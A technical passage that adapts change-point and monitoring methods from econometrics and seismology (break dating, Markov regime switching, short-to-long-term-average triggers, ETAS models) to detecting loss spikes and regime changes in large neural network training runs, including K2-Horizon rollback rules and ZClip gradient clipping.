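The split with the smallest squared error is the standard estimate of the date, and Jushan Bai derived a confidence interval for it in 1997. For a single shift of δ standard deviations in the mean of independent data, the 95% interval is

T̂₁ ± 11 / δ²

Econometricians can therefore date a shift of one standard deviation to within 11 observations either way, and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation to within 1,100. The length of the record does not appear in the formula, because observations far from the break add almost no information about its exact date. For benchmark scores taken every 5,000 steps, an error of 11 observations is 55,000 steps.

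Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued in 2007 that Bai's intervals are too narrow for small and moderate breaks. They proposed testing each candidate date and keeping every date the test does not reject. Hansen computed both kinds of interval for the US data.

| Possible break | Estimated date | Bai, 90% | Elliott–Müller, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the growth equation | 1980 Q4 | 1979 Q2 to 1982 Q2 | 1981 Q2 to 2011 Q2 |
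| Variance of growth | 1983 Q3 | 1983 Q2 to 1983 Q4 | 1980 Q4 to 1993 Q4 |

For the growth equation, the Elliott–Müller set covers thirty years and doesn't contain the estimated break date. Bai's interval is narrower, but it assumes that a break happened, so its narrowness is no evidence that one did. Hansen suggests calculating both, which seems right for training too.

### Several breaks

With several breaks, the analyst still uses least squares, choosing the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since three breaks in n observations would take on the order of n³ regressions.

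Bai and Pierre Perron set out the statistical theory for several breaks in 1998. Their companion paper, Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, solves the computing problem with dynamic programming, which builds the best answer for the whole sample from best answers for shorter ones. Let S(i, j) be the squared error from one regression fitted to observations i to j, and V(r, j) the smallest total error for the first j observations with r breaks. Then

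V(0, j) = S(1, j)
V(r, j) = min over i of [ V(r − 1, i) + S(i + 1, j) ]

The second line works because the error in the last segment does not depend on where the earlier breaks fall, so whatever the date of the last break, the data before it should be split in the way that is best for those data alone. The program stores the minimising i at each stage, then works backwards from the end of the sample to recover the break dates. There are only about n²/2 possible segments, however many breaks the analyst allows. Perron (1997), in *L'estimation de modèles avec changements structurels multiples*, reports that the algorithm is very efficient even with many changes.

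For 450,000 training steps, n²/2 is still about 100 billion. Averaging the loss over blocks of 100 steps reduces this number to about 10 million, which is easy to compute, but makes the break dates less precise and hides short spikes.

Trimming here means setting a minimum segment length. If the minimum is 15% of the sample, the 450,000-step run can have at most six segments, each at least 67,500 steps long, so two learning transitions 20,000 steps apart could not both appear as breaks. The minimum length is therefore a strong assumption about how fast regimes can follow one another, and anyone who applies the method to a training run should report how the break dates change with it. The analyst also has to choose the number of breaks.

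Hansen describes a sequential method that requires less computation. The analyst fits one break, splits the sample there, tests each part for another break, and then re-estimates the first date using only the data around it. If the sample has two true breaks and enough data, the first fit finds one of them.

Confidence intervals for break dates are worth checking in a second program. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber repeated Bai and Perron's analysis in different software. They confirmed most of the results but could not reproduce some of the confidence intervals, and they suspected numerical problems in the original software.

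### Monitoring as data arrive

All these tests use a fixed sample and are weakest near its end, the part a live monitor needs. In 2003, Andrews proposed a test for breaks at the end of a sample. It measures how badly the model fits the last few observations, then computes the same measure for every earlier block of equal length. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks that the model fits at least as badly. Applied to a training run, the test could show whether the latest 1,000 steps are unusual compared with earlier blocks of 1,000, without assuming normal errors.

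Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeating a standard one-shot test indefinitely as new data arrive will signal a nonexistent break with probability one. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm. A sum of n independent errors has a standard deviation proportional to √n, but given unlimited time the sum will exceed any fixed multiple of √n.

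Their solution is a boundary that grows slightly faster than √n. The analyst fits the model to a calibration period of m observations, then predicts each new observation from all earlier ones and adds up the standardised prediction errors, S(n). One boundary of this type raises an alarm when

|S(n)| > √[ (m + n) (a² + log((m + n)/m)) ]

With a² = 5.99 and a long calibration period, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is about 5%, however long monitoring continues. Control charts with a fixed threshold have no such guarantee.

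The guarantee makes detection slow late in a run. After 10,000 calibration steps, the sum needs about 250 steps to cross the boundary if the mean rises by one standard deviation at the start of monitoring. If the same shift comes 500,000 steps later, crossing typically takes about 2,250 steps, because the boundary has kept growing, whereas Page's CUSUM would have reset to zero many times. A training run has a known length, so it doesn't need a guarantee against false alarms that lasts forever. By the approximations used earlier for the 1.1-million-step run, Page's chart with a threshold of about 15.7 also has a 5% chance of any false alarm, and it would detect the shift in about 32 steps. However, the econometric boundary allows for error in the estimated baseline, while the chart's figures assume the baseline is known.

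Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) reduced the problem with late changes by basing their tests on estimates from a moving window of recent data. In their simulations, these tests compared favourably with Chu and colleagues' test when the change came late.

Economists have no better way than factory engineers to obtain a baseline. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020) extends this kind of monitoring to more complicated regressions, but it still relies on a calibration period that the analyst knows, or at least assumes, to be free of change.

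### Hamilton's regime-switching model

Recessions recur, but structural-break methods treat each regime as new. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) modelled US output growth as switching between positive and negative states, and suggested that the switches could serve as an objective definition of a recession. It modelled growth rather than output itself because output has a strong trend.

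A simplified version, from Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, has two equations:

y(t) = μ(s(t)) + ε(t), with ε(t) ~ N(0, σ²)
Prob( s(t) = j given s(t−1) = i ) = p(i, j)

Here y(t) is growth in quarter t, and s(t) is the hidden state, 1 for expansion and 2 for recession. The second equation describes a Markov chain. Song and Woźniak (2020) explain in *Markov Switching* that the probability of each state in the next period depends only on the current state, and that the transition matrix holds these probabilities. If p(1, 1) is 0.95, an expansion has a 5% chance of ending each quarter and lasts 20 quarters on average.

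Hamilton's filter updates the probability of each state when a new observation arrives, in three steps.

1. Predict. Use the transition matrix to turn the last period's probabilities into a forecast for this period.
2. Weigh. Multiply each forecast by the likelihood of the new observation in that state.
3. Normalise. Divide the products by their sum, so that they add up to one.

Suppose growth averages 4.5% in expansions and −1% in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An expansion has a 95% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 75% chance. The 4.5% is Hamilton's figure, and the others are round numbers chosen for illustration. Last quarter the probability of expansion was 0.90, and this quarter's growth is −2%.

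| Step | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Predict | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.88 | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.12 |
| Likelihood of −2% growth | 0.0127 | 0.1258 |
| Weigh | 0.88 × 0.0127 = 0.0112 | 0.12 × 0.1258 = 0.0151 |
| Normalise | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The new figure is about ten times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, but the prior probability of recession was low, so the updated probability is only slightly above one half.

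The sum of the two products, 0.0263, is the likelihood of the new observation given the past. Multiplying these sums over the whole sample gives the likelihood of the data. The analyst can estimate the means, the variance and the transition probabilities by maximising this likelihood, without first labelling the recessions. Hamilton found that the estimates were very similar to values calculated from the official recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

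### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

The 0.57 in the table is a filtered probability, because it uses only the data available at the time. A smoothed probability also uses later data. The calculation starts at the end of the sample and works backwards:

Prob(s(t) = i given all data) = Prob(s(t) = i given data to t) × Σⱼ p(i, j) × Prob(s(t+1) = j given all data) / Prob(s(t+1) = j given data to t)

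The ratio on the right measures how much the later data raised or lowered the probability of each state at t + 1. In the example, the probability that the recession had already begun rises from 0.57 to 0.88 if growth is −2% again the next quarter, and falls to 0.33 if growth rebounds to 5%.

A live monitor can use only filtered probabilities, or smoothed ones if it waits briefly for more data. Hamilton has published US recession probabilities each quarter since 2005, using one extra quarter of data and never revising them, and they have tracked the NBER's dates closely. Full smoothing is better for dating a change in a finished training run. But if a study measures detection delay using probabilities smoothed over the whole run, the result depends on data that a live monitor would not have had.

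### States that return and states that do not

The EM algorithm, a common way to maximise the likelihood, repeatedly estimates each transition probability p(i, j) as the expected number of moves from state i to state j, divided by the expected number of periods in state i from which a move could occur. With a dozen recessions, there are a dozen moves to count in each direction, and every recession contributes to the estimate of growth during recessions.

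A network that has grokked modular division or formed induction heads would ordinarily keep the ability, so it may never return to the earlier regime. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, represents a permanent shift by setting the probability of staying in the new state to one. He generally prefers to allow for a return, which makes sense for recessions and government policy but less so for an acquired ability.

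*Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) joins the two approaches by restricting the Markov chain. At each step, the process can only stay in its current state or move to the next one. This is a change-point model, but the filter and smoother still apply, so they give a probability for each possible break date. With six states, the restriction reduces the number of free transition probabilities from 30 to five.

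Even five are too many to estimate precisely from a single run. Suppose a run spends 10,000 steps in its first regime and then leaves. The best estimate of that regime's average duration is 10,000 steps, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2,700 to 395,000 steps because it is based on one departure. The run never leaves its last regime, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is that the regime lasts forever. Forty seeds that followed the same path and also averaged 10,000 steps in the first regime would narrow its interval to between 7,500 and 14,000 steps.

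This uncertainty has little effect on the dating of a clear change. If the leaving probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the filter needs roughly five more or fewer observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and about 460 more or fewer to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. The uncertainty has a much larger effect on forecasts of when the next change will come, since they depend directly on the leaving probability.

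Online use is harder because the filter needs the likelihood of each new observation in every state, including states the run has not yet reached. An economist can use earlier recessions to describe the next one, but a training run contains no data on a regime before that regime begins. Earlier runs can supply those data if they pass through the same regimes. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted hidden Markov models to training runs from 40 seeds per task. All 40 runs of an image classifier followed the same path, while runs on modular addition branched. Branching leaves fewer runs for estimating each path, and for the largest language models even a second run is usually too expensive.

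Loss spikes are more like recessions, because a run can enter and leave them many times. The final history of the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run still contains 83 episodes of high loss. A two-state switching model could use these episodes to estimate how often spikes begin and how long they last, provided that it measures each loss relative to recent values, since the normal level keeps falling.

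## How do seismologists find onsets and changes in event rates?

Seismologists find the moment when a wave arrives by examining a seismogram, a dense record of ground motion that resembles a loss curve. To decide whether earthquakes have become more or less frequent, they use a catalogue of earthquake times and sizes, which resembles a list of a training run's loss spikes.

### Triggering on a local baseline

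Noise at a seismic station varies with wind, traffic and the time of day, so a fixed threshold would raise constant alarms at some hours and miss earthquakes at others. The standard trigger compares the trace with its own recent past. As Sabbione and Velis (2013) describe it, a program averages some measure of activity over a short window and a long one, and declares an event when the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold. With the squared trace as the measure:

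STA(n) = average of x² over the last S samples
LTA(n) = average of x² over the last L samples
trigger if STA(n) / LTA(n) exceeds the threshold

Rex Allen built the best-known version in 1978. Küperkoch, Meier and Diehl (2011), in *Automated Event and Phase Identification*, ran his method with windows of 0.1 and 5 seconds for nearby earthquakes, and 10 and 50 seconds for distant ones.

Take a short trace in which the wave arrives at the ninth sample:

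1, −2, 1, −1, 2, −1, 1, −1, 5, −6, 4, −5

With windows of two and eight samples, the ratio is 0.57 at sample 8, 2.74 at sample 9 and 3.49 at sample 10, so a threshold of 3 triggers one sample late. At sample 12 the shaking is about as strong as before, but the ratio has dropped to 1.50 because the long window now contains more of the signal.

A moving baseline adjusts to changes in the noise, but also to any lasting change, so Allen's method freezes the reference level once the trigger fires. It then measures how long the activity lasts and rejects anything too brief to be an earthquake. Single stations still produce many false triggers, so a local network usually declares an event only when three or four stations trigger within a few seconds of each other.

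The moving baseline suits training because the loss usually declines slowly. Halfway through the run of Donaghy and colleagues, their fitted curve falls by less than 0.002 over 500 steps, so the decline that undermines a fixed control chart would hardly affect a 500-step baseline. A monitor would first have to subtract a running average, since the loss fluctuates around a positive level instead of zero. In the raw loss, the *K2-Horizon* spike from 0.89 to 1.07 is a rise of only 20%. The method would also miss gradual problems. When the gradient norm rises slowly over thousands of steps, the short-window and long-window averages rise together and their ratio stays close to one.

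The rule about several stations is harder to apply to neural network training. Two stations have largely separate noise, but the loss and the gradient norm are computed from the same batch, so one odd batch can trigger a detection in both.

### Dating the onset

Seismologists need precise arrival times to locate an earthquake. P waves, the first to arrive, travel through the crust at roughly 6 kilometres per second, so a timing error of 0.1 seconds corresponds to a distance error of about 600 metres. After a detector triggers, a second program called a picker goes back over the trace to time the onset.

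One common picker uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by its fit with a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. The picker splits the window after every sample k in turn and gives each side its own variance. In essentially the form that Maeda published in 1985, the score is

AIC(k) = k log s₁²(k) + (N − k) log s₂²(k)

where N is the number of samples in the window, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances before and after the split. For the twelve-sample trace, with its mean taken as zero, the score is 19.5 for a split after sample 7, 17.4 after sample 8 and 22.9 after sample 9. The minimum correctly puts the arrival at sample 9. This is the same search over splits that dates a shift in the mean, applied to a change in variance.

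Sleeman and van Eck (1999), in *Robust automatic P-phase picking*, used a version that allows for autocorrelation. It fits an autoregressive model, which predicts each sample from the M samples before it, to a stretch of noise and another to a stretch of signal. The variances of the prediction errors, σ₁² and σ₂², then replace the raw variances:

AIC(k) = (k − M) log σ₁² + (N − M − k) log σ₂² + constant

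They set M to 8. Because the models describe how successive samples relate, this picker can detect a change in frequency even when the amplitude stays the same. Küperkoch and colleagues confirmed this on artificial traces. On two recordings of nearby earthquakes, the picker was within 0.05 seconds of an analyst, but on distant earthquakes the gap reached 2.7 seconds. Analysts also disagree with each other, and in one comparison that Küperkoch and colleagues cite, different institutions' picks of the same event had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

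The AIC picker assumes that a short window contains exactly two regimes, each stationary within that window. The window lasted 12 seconds in the tests by Küperkoch and colleagues, so this assumption is much weaker than stationarity over a whole record. The picker needs a trigger to choose the window, because the score has a minimum somewhere even in pure noise. In training, the same two-stage method could first detect a loss spike and then estimate the step at which it began, which would help engineers decide which checkpoint to resume from.

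Neural networks now do much of the work of building earthquake catalogues. PhaseNet, which Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza developed in the late 2010s, was trained on several hundred thousand recordings with arrivals marked by analysts. For each sample in a recording, it gives the probability of a P arrival, an arrival of the slower S wave, or neither. The older triggers are still used where speed and simplicity matter. Allen's picker runs in Earthworm, the real-time system of the US Geological Survey, and engineers also use short-to-long ratios to detect tiny earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing. The older methods are easier to adapt to monitoring neural network training, because few training teams could assemble hundreds of thousands of labelled loss spikes.

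### When one event triggers others

Earthquakes cluster because each one can trigger more. Yosihiko Ogata's ETAS model (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), from 1988, builds this into the expected rate. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, write it as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ), summed over all earlier earthquakes
κ(m) = A exp(α(m − m₀))
g(t) = ((p − 1)/c) (1 + t/c)^(−p)

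λ(t) is the expected rate at time t, given the earthquakes before t. The constant μ is the background rate. An earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers κ(m) others on average, and the function g describes how these aftershocks are spread over time, with most coming early. The smallest magnitude in the catalogue is m₀.

Suppose the background rate is one earthquake a day, c is 0.01 days and p is 1.2. A large earthquake with κ = 100 then directly triggers about 60 aftershocks on the first day, five on the second and one every two days by the tenth. A test that assumes a constant rate of one a day would signal a new regime when the cluster started, with more than 60 events on the first day, and another when it faded, even though none of the model's parameters had changed.

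Smaller clusters also distort such a test. If each earthquake directly triggers 0.8 others on average, each background event produces an average of five events, including itself. Even if every earthquake had the same expected number of direct aftershocks, the number of events in a long window would have 25 times the variance of a constant-rate process with the same mean. A count three standard deviations from the mean under the constant-rate model would be only 0.6 standard deviations away once clustering is included, and counts at least that extreme occur more than half the time.

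Ogata (1988), in *Statistical models for earthquake occurrences and residual analysis for point processes*, avoided the problem by changing the time scale. Each event time tᵢ becomes the number of events the model expected up to then:

τᵢ = ∫ λ(s) ds, from 0 to tᵢ

If the model is right, the transformed times form a Poisson process with a constant rate of one, so a constant-rate test is valid on the new scale. In the example, the first day after the large earthquake takes up more than 60 units of transformed time, and a quiet day takes up about one. Ogata used the method on Japanese earthquakes from 1885 to 1980, partly to study whether a quiet period could help predict a major earthquake.

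A region is in relative quiescence when it has fewer earthquakes than ETAS predicts. It can still be very active, for example when aftershocks die away faster than expected. To test for such a change, Ogata fits one ETAS model to the whole period and separate models to the data before and after a candidate date. He accepts a change if

AIC(before) + AIC(after) + 2q < AIC(whole)

The AIC already penalizes the five extra parameters, and q adds a penalty for searching for the date of the change. This penalty grows with the number of events and is zero if the analyst chose the date in advance. The larger critical values that Andrews derived for structural breaks correct for the same kind of search.

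The test is only as reliable as the fitted model. Seismic networks miss many small earthquakes after a large one, and Zhuang and Sornette warn that these gaps can bias ETAS simulations. Missing records can therefore look like quiescence.

A simpler model can be enough when the change is very large. In Oklahoma, wastewater disposal from oil and gas production raised the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more from a couple a year before 2009 to several hundred a year in 2014 and 2015. In 2017, Abhineet Gupta and Jack Baker divided the area into a grid and used a Bayesian change-point model to estimate, at each point, the probability that the rate had changed, the date of the change, and the rates before and after. Their model assumes a constant rate before and after the change, so analysts have to remove aftershocks first, and the result can depend on which events they classify as aftershocks.

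Loss spikes in large runs can also come in clusters. A self-exciting model like ETAS could describe them, though this is a proposal and not an established method. Spike height would replace earthquake magnitude, and training steps would replace days. Engineers could then ask whether a run had become less stable or was only showing the aftereffects of one bad spike.

The proposal has two difficulties. Spikes may cluster because they share a cause, such as a patch of repetitive text, and a self-exciting model could fit that pattern even if no spike triggered another. The record is also incomplete and biased, because the team discarded branches that probably included some of the worst clusters. The first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run has 83 episodes left, which is not many for estimating five parameters.

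### A warning rule from earthquake sizes

After a damaging earthquake, people want to know whether a larger one is coming. Past records put the chance at about 5% within five days and 10 kilometres. Gulia and Wiemer (2019), in *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks*, proposed a sharper answer based on the sizes of the smaller earthquakes that follow. The number N of earthquakes above magnitude M usually follows

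log₁₀ N = a − bM

With b = 1, earthquakes above magnitude 4 are ten times as common as those above magnitude 5. A lower b means a larger share of large earthquakes. Laboratory and field studies link a low b to high stress in the rock, and b normally rises after a mainshock.

Their "foreshock traffic light" compares b near the fault with its earlier background value. A rise of 10% or more gives green, meaning ordinary aftershocks. A fall of 10% or more gives red, a warning of a larger earthquake, and anything in between gives yellow. They applied the rule to 29 past sequences with good enough data.

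| Light | Sequences | Followed by a larger earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 18 | 0 |
| Yellow | 8 | 0 |
| Red | 3 | 2 |

Gulia and Wiemer report an accuracy of 95% (20 out of 21), excluding the yellow cases. Always predicting that no larger earthquake would follow would have been right in 19 of the same 21 cases. The rule caught both larger earthquakes, but with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate extends down to 16%. These two sequences, Amatrice–Norcia in Italy and Kumamoto in Japan, were also the main original evidence for the idea. Gulia and Wiemer put the probability of doing this well by chance below 1%, but that calculation treats the rule as if they had fixed it before seeing the data. They themselves called for tests on future earthquakes.

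The threshold is also close to the noise in estimates of b. The standard error of b is about b/√n for n earthquakes, which is 5% of b for 400 earthquakes. The method accepts windows with as few as 50 usable earthquakes, where the standard error is 14%, larger than the change in b that turns the light red.

### The rule on new earthquakes

The first new case came in July 2019, when a magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, was followed by one of magnitude 7.1. Gulia and Wiemer (2020) reported in a conference abstract, also titled *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks*, that b fell by 23% after the first shock and was 26% above background after the second. The light would have been red after the first shock and green after the second, which matches the theory.

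Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020), in *Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)*, got a red light and then a yellow one. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different reasonable settings, such as the start date of the background data and the length of the period to discard after each shock. Only 7.4% of these runs classified both phases correctly, and 76.7% gave a neutral result. They also tested a 2020 sequence in Puerto Rico, where the light stayed red after the largest shock.

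In *Comment on "Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)"* (2021), Gulia and Wiemer objected that this test was unfair, listing at least six departures from their method. For the larger Ridgecrest earthquake, these departures left only about 1% of the background data and gave a background b of 1.10 instead of 0.87. They considered the Puerto Rico catalogue unsuitable for the test because its b ranged from below 1.0 to 1.6 depending on the smallest magnitude included. No larger earthquake had followed in Puerto Rico by December 2020.

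Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues replied that four of the six choices followed the published instructions, which left matters such as the start date to expert judgement. They had started in 2000 to avoid earlier earthquake sequences, while Gulia and Wiemer had started in 1981. One of the two choices that departed from the instructions concerned a correction for missing small earthquakes. When Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues applied this correction once, as Gulia and Wiemer wanted, and kept their other settings, the light after the larger Ridgecrest shock turned red, whereas earlier analyses of the same aftershocks had given green and yellow.

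Kumamoto, one of the original two successes, is also disputed. *Changes in seismicity pattern due to the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake sequence* (2021) mapped b-values across the region and found an area where they corresponded to a green alert before the larger shock.

Later work relies less on judgement. A 2022 talk at the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) presented a method that estimates b from the differences in magnitude between successive earthquakes, which makes the estimate much less sensitive to unrecorded small events. The method mostly confirmed the fall in b before several mainshocks. *Improving the Foreshock Traffic Light Systems for Real-Time Discrimination* (2024) used it to remove some of the expert judgements from the rule, but tested the new version on past earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette still conclude that many past claims about changes in b lack adequate statistical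 support. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) also cautions against treating such changes as direct evidence of a coming large earthquake.

The fall in b may be real, but the published rule left so many choices open that its 95% figure is not a reliable guide to how it would perform on new cases. Proposed precursors of learning transitions could have the same problem, since a researcher can adjust the metric, the baseline and the threshold on runs whose outcome is already known. A fair test would fix all three in advance, apply the rule to runs with new seeds, count the cases where it gives no answer, and compare its performance with that of always predicting no transition. Seismologists may have to wait years for enough large earthquakes to do this, whereas a researcher working with small networks can train new ones on demand.

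## How are loss spikes and hardware faults caught in large training runs?

Training teams count loss spikes after a run to measure how stable it was. They also monitor for spikes during a run, when an alarm can send training back to an earlier checkpoint, so a false alarm can waste work. For its 375-billion-parameter model, *K2-Horizon* used a relative score to count spikes and fixed loss limits to raise alarms.

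### Counting spikes in a finished run

The score comes from *K2-V2*, the team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. Let y(t) be the loss at step t, and m(t) the median loss in a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. Then

MAD(t) = median of |y(s) − m(s)| over the steps s in the window
z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 × MAD(t))

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the data are normal. An episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps. The lower threshold for ending an episode keeps one fluctuating spike from counting as several.

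An episode in *K2-Horizon* shows why the score uses medians. From step 84,114, on a branch that the team later discarded, the loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps. A single-step jump of 0.18 scored about 15, which implies that the usual fluctuation was about 0.012. In a window of 2,100 steps, those 151 losses would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.28, so a score based on it would reach 5 only at a loss of about 2.4. The median would rise by only about 0.001, and a loss of about 0.96 would still score 5 with the median-based method.

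| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Episodes in the final history | 83 | 71 |
| Episodes on discarded branches | 184 | 38 |
| Rollbacks past the latest checkpoint | 29 | 11 |
| Alarms expected from normal noise | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The last row is a calculation rather than a figure the team reported. Independent normal noise exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million steps, which gives 0.13 expected alarms over the final history, compared with the 154 episodes the team found.

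The noise may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, though. If it followed Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, about 90 steps would score above 5 without any spike. The heights of the episodes are better evidence of real spikes than their number. The median phase-1 episode peaked at 17 and the largest at about 950, and such noise would almost never reach 17. The ten episodes in the second and third stages of mid-training, which followed pre-training, all peaked between 5.0 and 5.8, so some of them could be ordinary noise.

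The counts also depend on hindsight, because the team scored discarded branches against the median and spread of the final history, which weren't known yet while the run was still branching.

In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate decayed, the vast majority of loss spikes occurred in the first 40% of the run. In the *K2-Horizon* runs that held the learning rate at its peak, 43% to 67% did, and the team suspects the schedule explains the difference. If so, a two-state switching model with a fixed chance of entering the spike state would suit a constant learning rate much better than a decaying one.

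The gradient norm gave almost no warning of loss spikes. The team modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. When the log gradient norm had risen by one standard deviation over the previous ten steps, a spike's odds were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable additional effect. A spike began about once every 2,500 steps in the final history of phase 1, so even a rise of two standard deviations would mean only about one spike per 700 steps. The team also thinks the rise in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself. Karlov and Kravatskiy did get advance warnings of loss spikes, but in small transformers.

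### Fixed limits on a moving loss

The live monitor in *K2-Horizon* checked the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes and rolled the run back to a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and the largest exceeded 1.2. Requiring ten consecutive losses screens out brief spikes, and the 1.2 limit screens out a loss that is high but steady. A looser test, which required five consecutive losses above 0.95 with the largest above 0.99, only sent a message.

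These limits fit the end of phase 1, when the loss averaged 0.88, but not phase 2, when the new data kept the average between 0.98 and 1.10. The team says the limits must be retuned when the loss range shifts. The table below shows inferred results for the old limits without retuning, assuming independent normal noise with the same standard deviation of 0.012.

| | End of phase 1 | Phase 2, step 50,000 | End of phase 2 |
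|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Chance that ten ordinary losses all exceed 0.97 | Near 0 | 99.6% | 10% |
| Chance that five ordinary losses trigger a message | Near 0 | Near 100% | 66% |
| Distance from the average up to 1.2 | 27 σ | 16 σ | 18 σ |

At step 50,000 of phase 2, ordinary losses would meet the first restart condition, so a single step above 1.2 would trigger a restart. A one-step spike as high as the median phase-1 episode would be enough, even though the ten-step rule is meant to ignore brief spikes. Messages would also arrive at almost every reading.

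Relative limits would avoid this problem. Requiring ten steps with z above 7.5, including one above 27, would roughly match the phase-1 settings at any loss level. But a trailing median, like the seismologists' moving baseline, adapts to lasting changes. After a lasting jump in the loss, the score would fall back towards zero within about 1,050 steps, half the window, and a slow enough rise would never trigger an alarm. A fixed limit well above the normal range would catch a large rise of either kind, so a team has good reason to use both relative and fixed limits. A forecast from other model sizes could also serve as a baseline, since the normalised losses of four smaller *K2-Horizon* models followed nearly the same path.

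The live monitor in *K2-V2* used the same two conditions but checked them at every iteration, with separate settings for alerts and restarts. When it detected a spike at step t, it returned the run to

t(rollback) = ⌊t / I⌋ × I

where I is the number of steps between checkpoints. An alarm that needs ten high losses comes at least nine steps after the spike began. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, roughly 4% of alarms would therefore send the run back to a checkpoint saved during the spike. *K2-Horizon* counts back from the first flagged step, which avoids this error.

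### Spikes that replay

Resuming from an earlier checkpoint does not always prevent another spike. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss in *K2-Horizon* jumped to about 18, and the team resumed from step 199,500. Across ten such resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. A replay from step 196,000 then passed the same point without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500.

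Spikes then recurred at later steps, near 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after rolling back to step 200,000.

A resumed run starts with the same weights and optimiser averages and normally sees the same data, so it tends to repeat the same failure. Starting further back gives small numerical differences more time to change the weights. The deeper rollback worked, which suggests that the data alone did not cause the spike. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar evidence from an earlier 540-billion-parameter model, where replaying the batch that preceded a spike did not consistently reproduce the spike.

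Replays also inflate spike counts, because repeated failures at the same step are counted as separate episodes, each on its own discarded branch. Five failures at one step are much weaker evidence of general instability than five spread over the run, so anyone modeling how often spikes occur should first group them by location in the run.

The team set no limit on how many times the monitor could resume from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures there are a sign that an engineer should step in. After more than forty resumes, an automatic rule seems worth trying, such as going back twice as far after every third failure at the same place.

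### Acting before the weights change

A training program computes the loss before it updates the weights, so it can skip a suspicious update without going back to a checkpoint. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, describes a program that skips the update when it detects a spike and returns the data to later batches at random. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate. Returning the data at random separates the batch from the optimiser state that helped cause the spike, whereas replaying from a recent checkpoint combines them again.

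*K2-V2* distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. It rolls back training only for wide spikes. A rule that acts within the step cannot make this distinction, because it must act before anyone knows how long the spike will last.

Kumar and colleagues act on the gradient norm instead. ZClip keeps moving averages of the norm's mean μ and variance σ², giving the newest value a weight of 0.03, so the influence of old data halves about every 23 steps. If the current norm g has a score z = (g − μ)/σ above 2.5, the program shrinks the gradient to a norm of

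g* = μ + (2.5² / z) σ

The larger a spike is, the closer ZClip brings it to the average. Suppose the gradient norm has averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a gradient with a norm of 0.9 arrives. The usual fixed limit of 1.0 would leave it unchanged. ZClip cuts the norm to 0.29 because it is 7 standard deviations above the average.

Normally distributed noise would exceed the threshold about once in 160 steps, or 2,800 times in 450,000 steps. Each false alarm only makes one update slightly smaller, so this rate is tolerable here, though it would be too high for a rule that restarts the run.

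| Rule | Signal | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, *K2-V2* | Loss over several steps | Return to a checkpoint | Up to a few hundred steps, plus a restart |
| *Every FLOP Counts* | Loss at one step | Skip the update, retry the data later | One update |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gradient norm at one step | Shrink the gradient | Part of one update |

At a high learning rate, a one-billion-parameter model diverged both without gradient clipping and with a fixed clipping limit of 1.0, but trained stably with ZClip. Spikes still occurred in the most extreme settings. The test covered only one small model, so it does not show how well ZClip works at the scale of *K2-Horizon*.

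ZClip also has trouble with lasting changes. It updates its averages with the shrunken norm g* so that one spike does not inflate them. By the published formulas, if the norm rose suddenly and permanently by more than about seven standard deviations, the shrunken values would vary so little that the estimate of σ would fall. Every later gradient would then score higher, and the averages would never reach the new level. When engineers deliberately change the data or batch size, they could fix this by repeating the 25-step warm-up that sets the first averages.

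### Monitors inside the network

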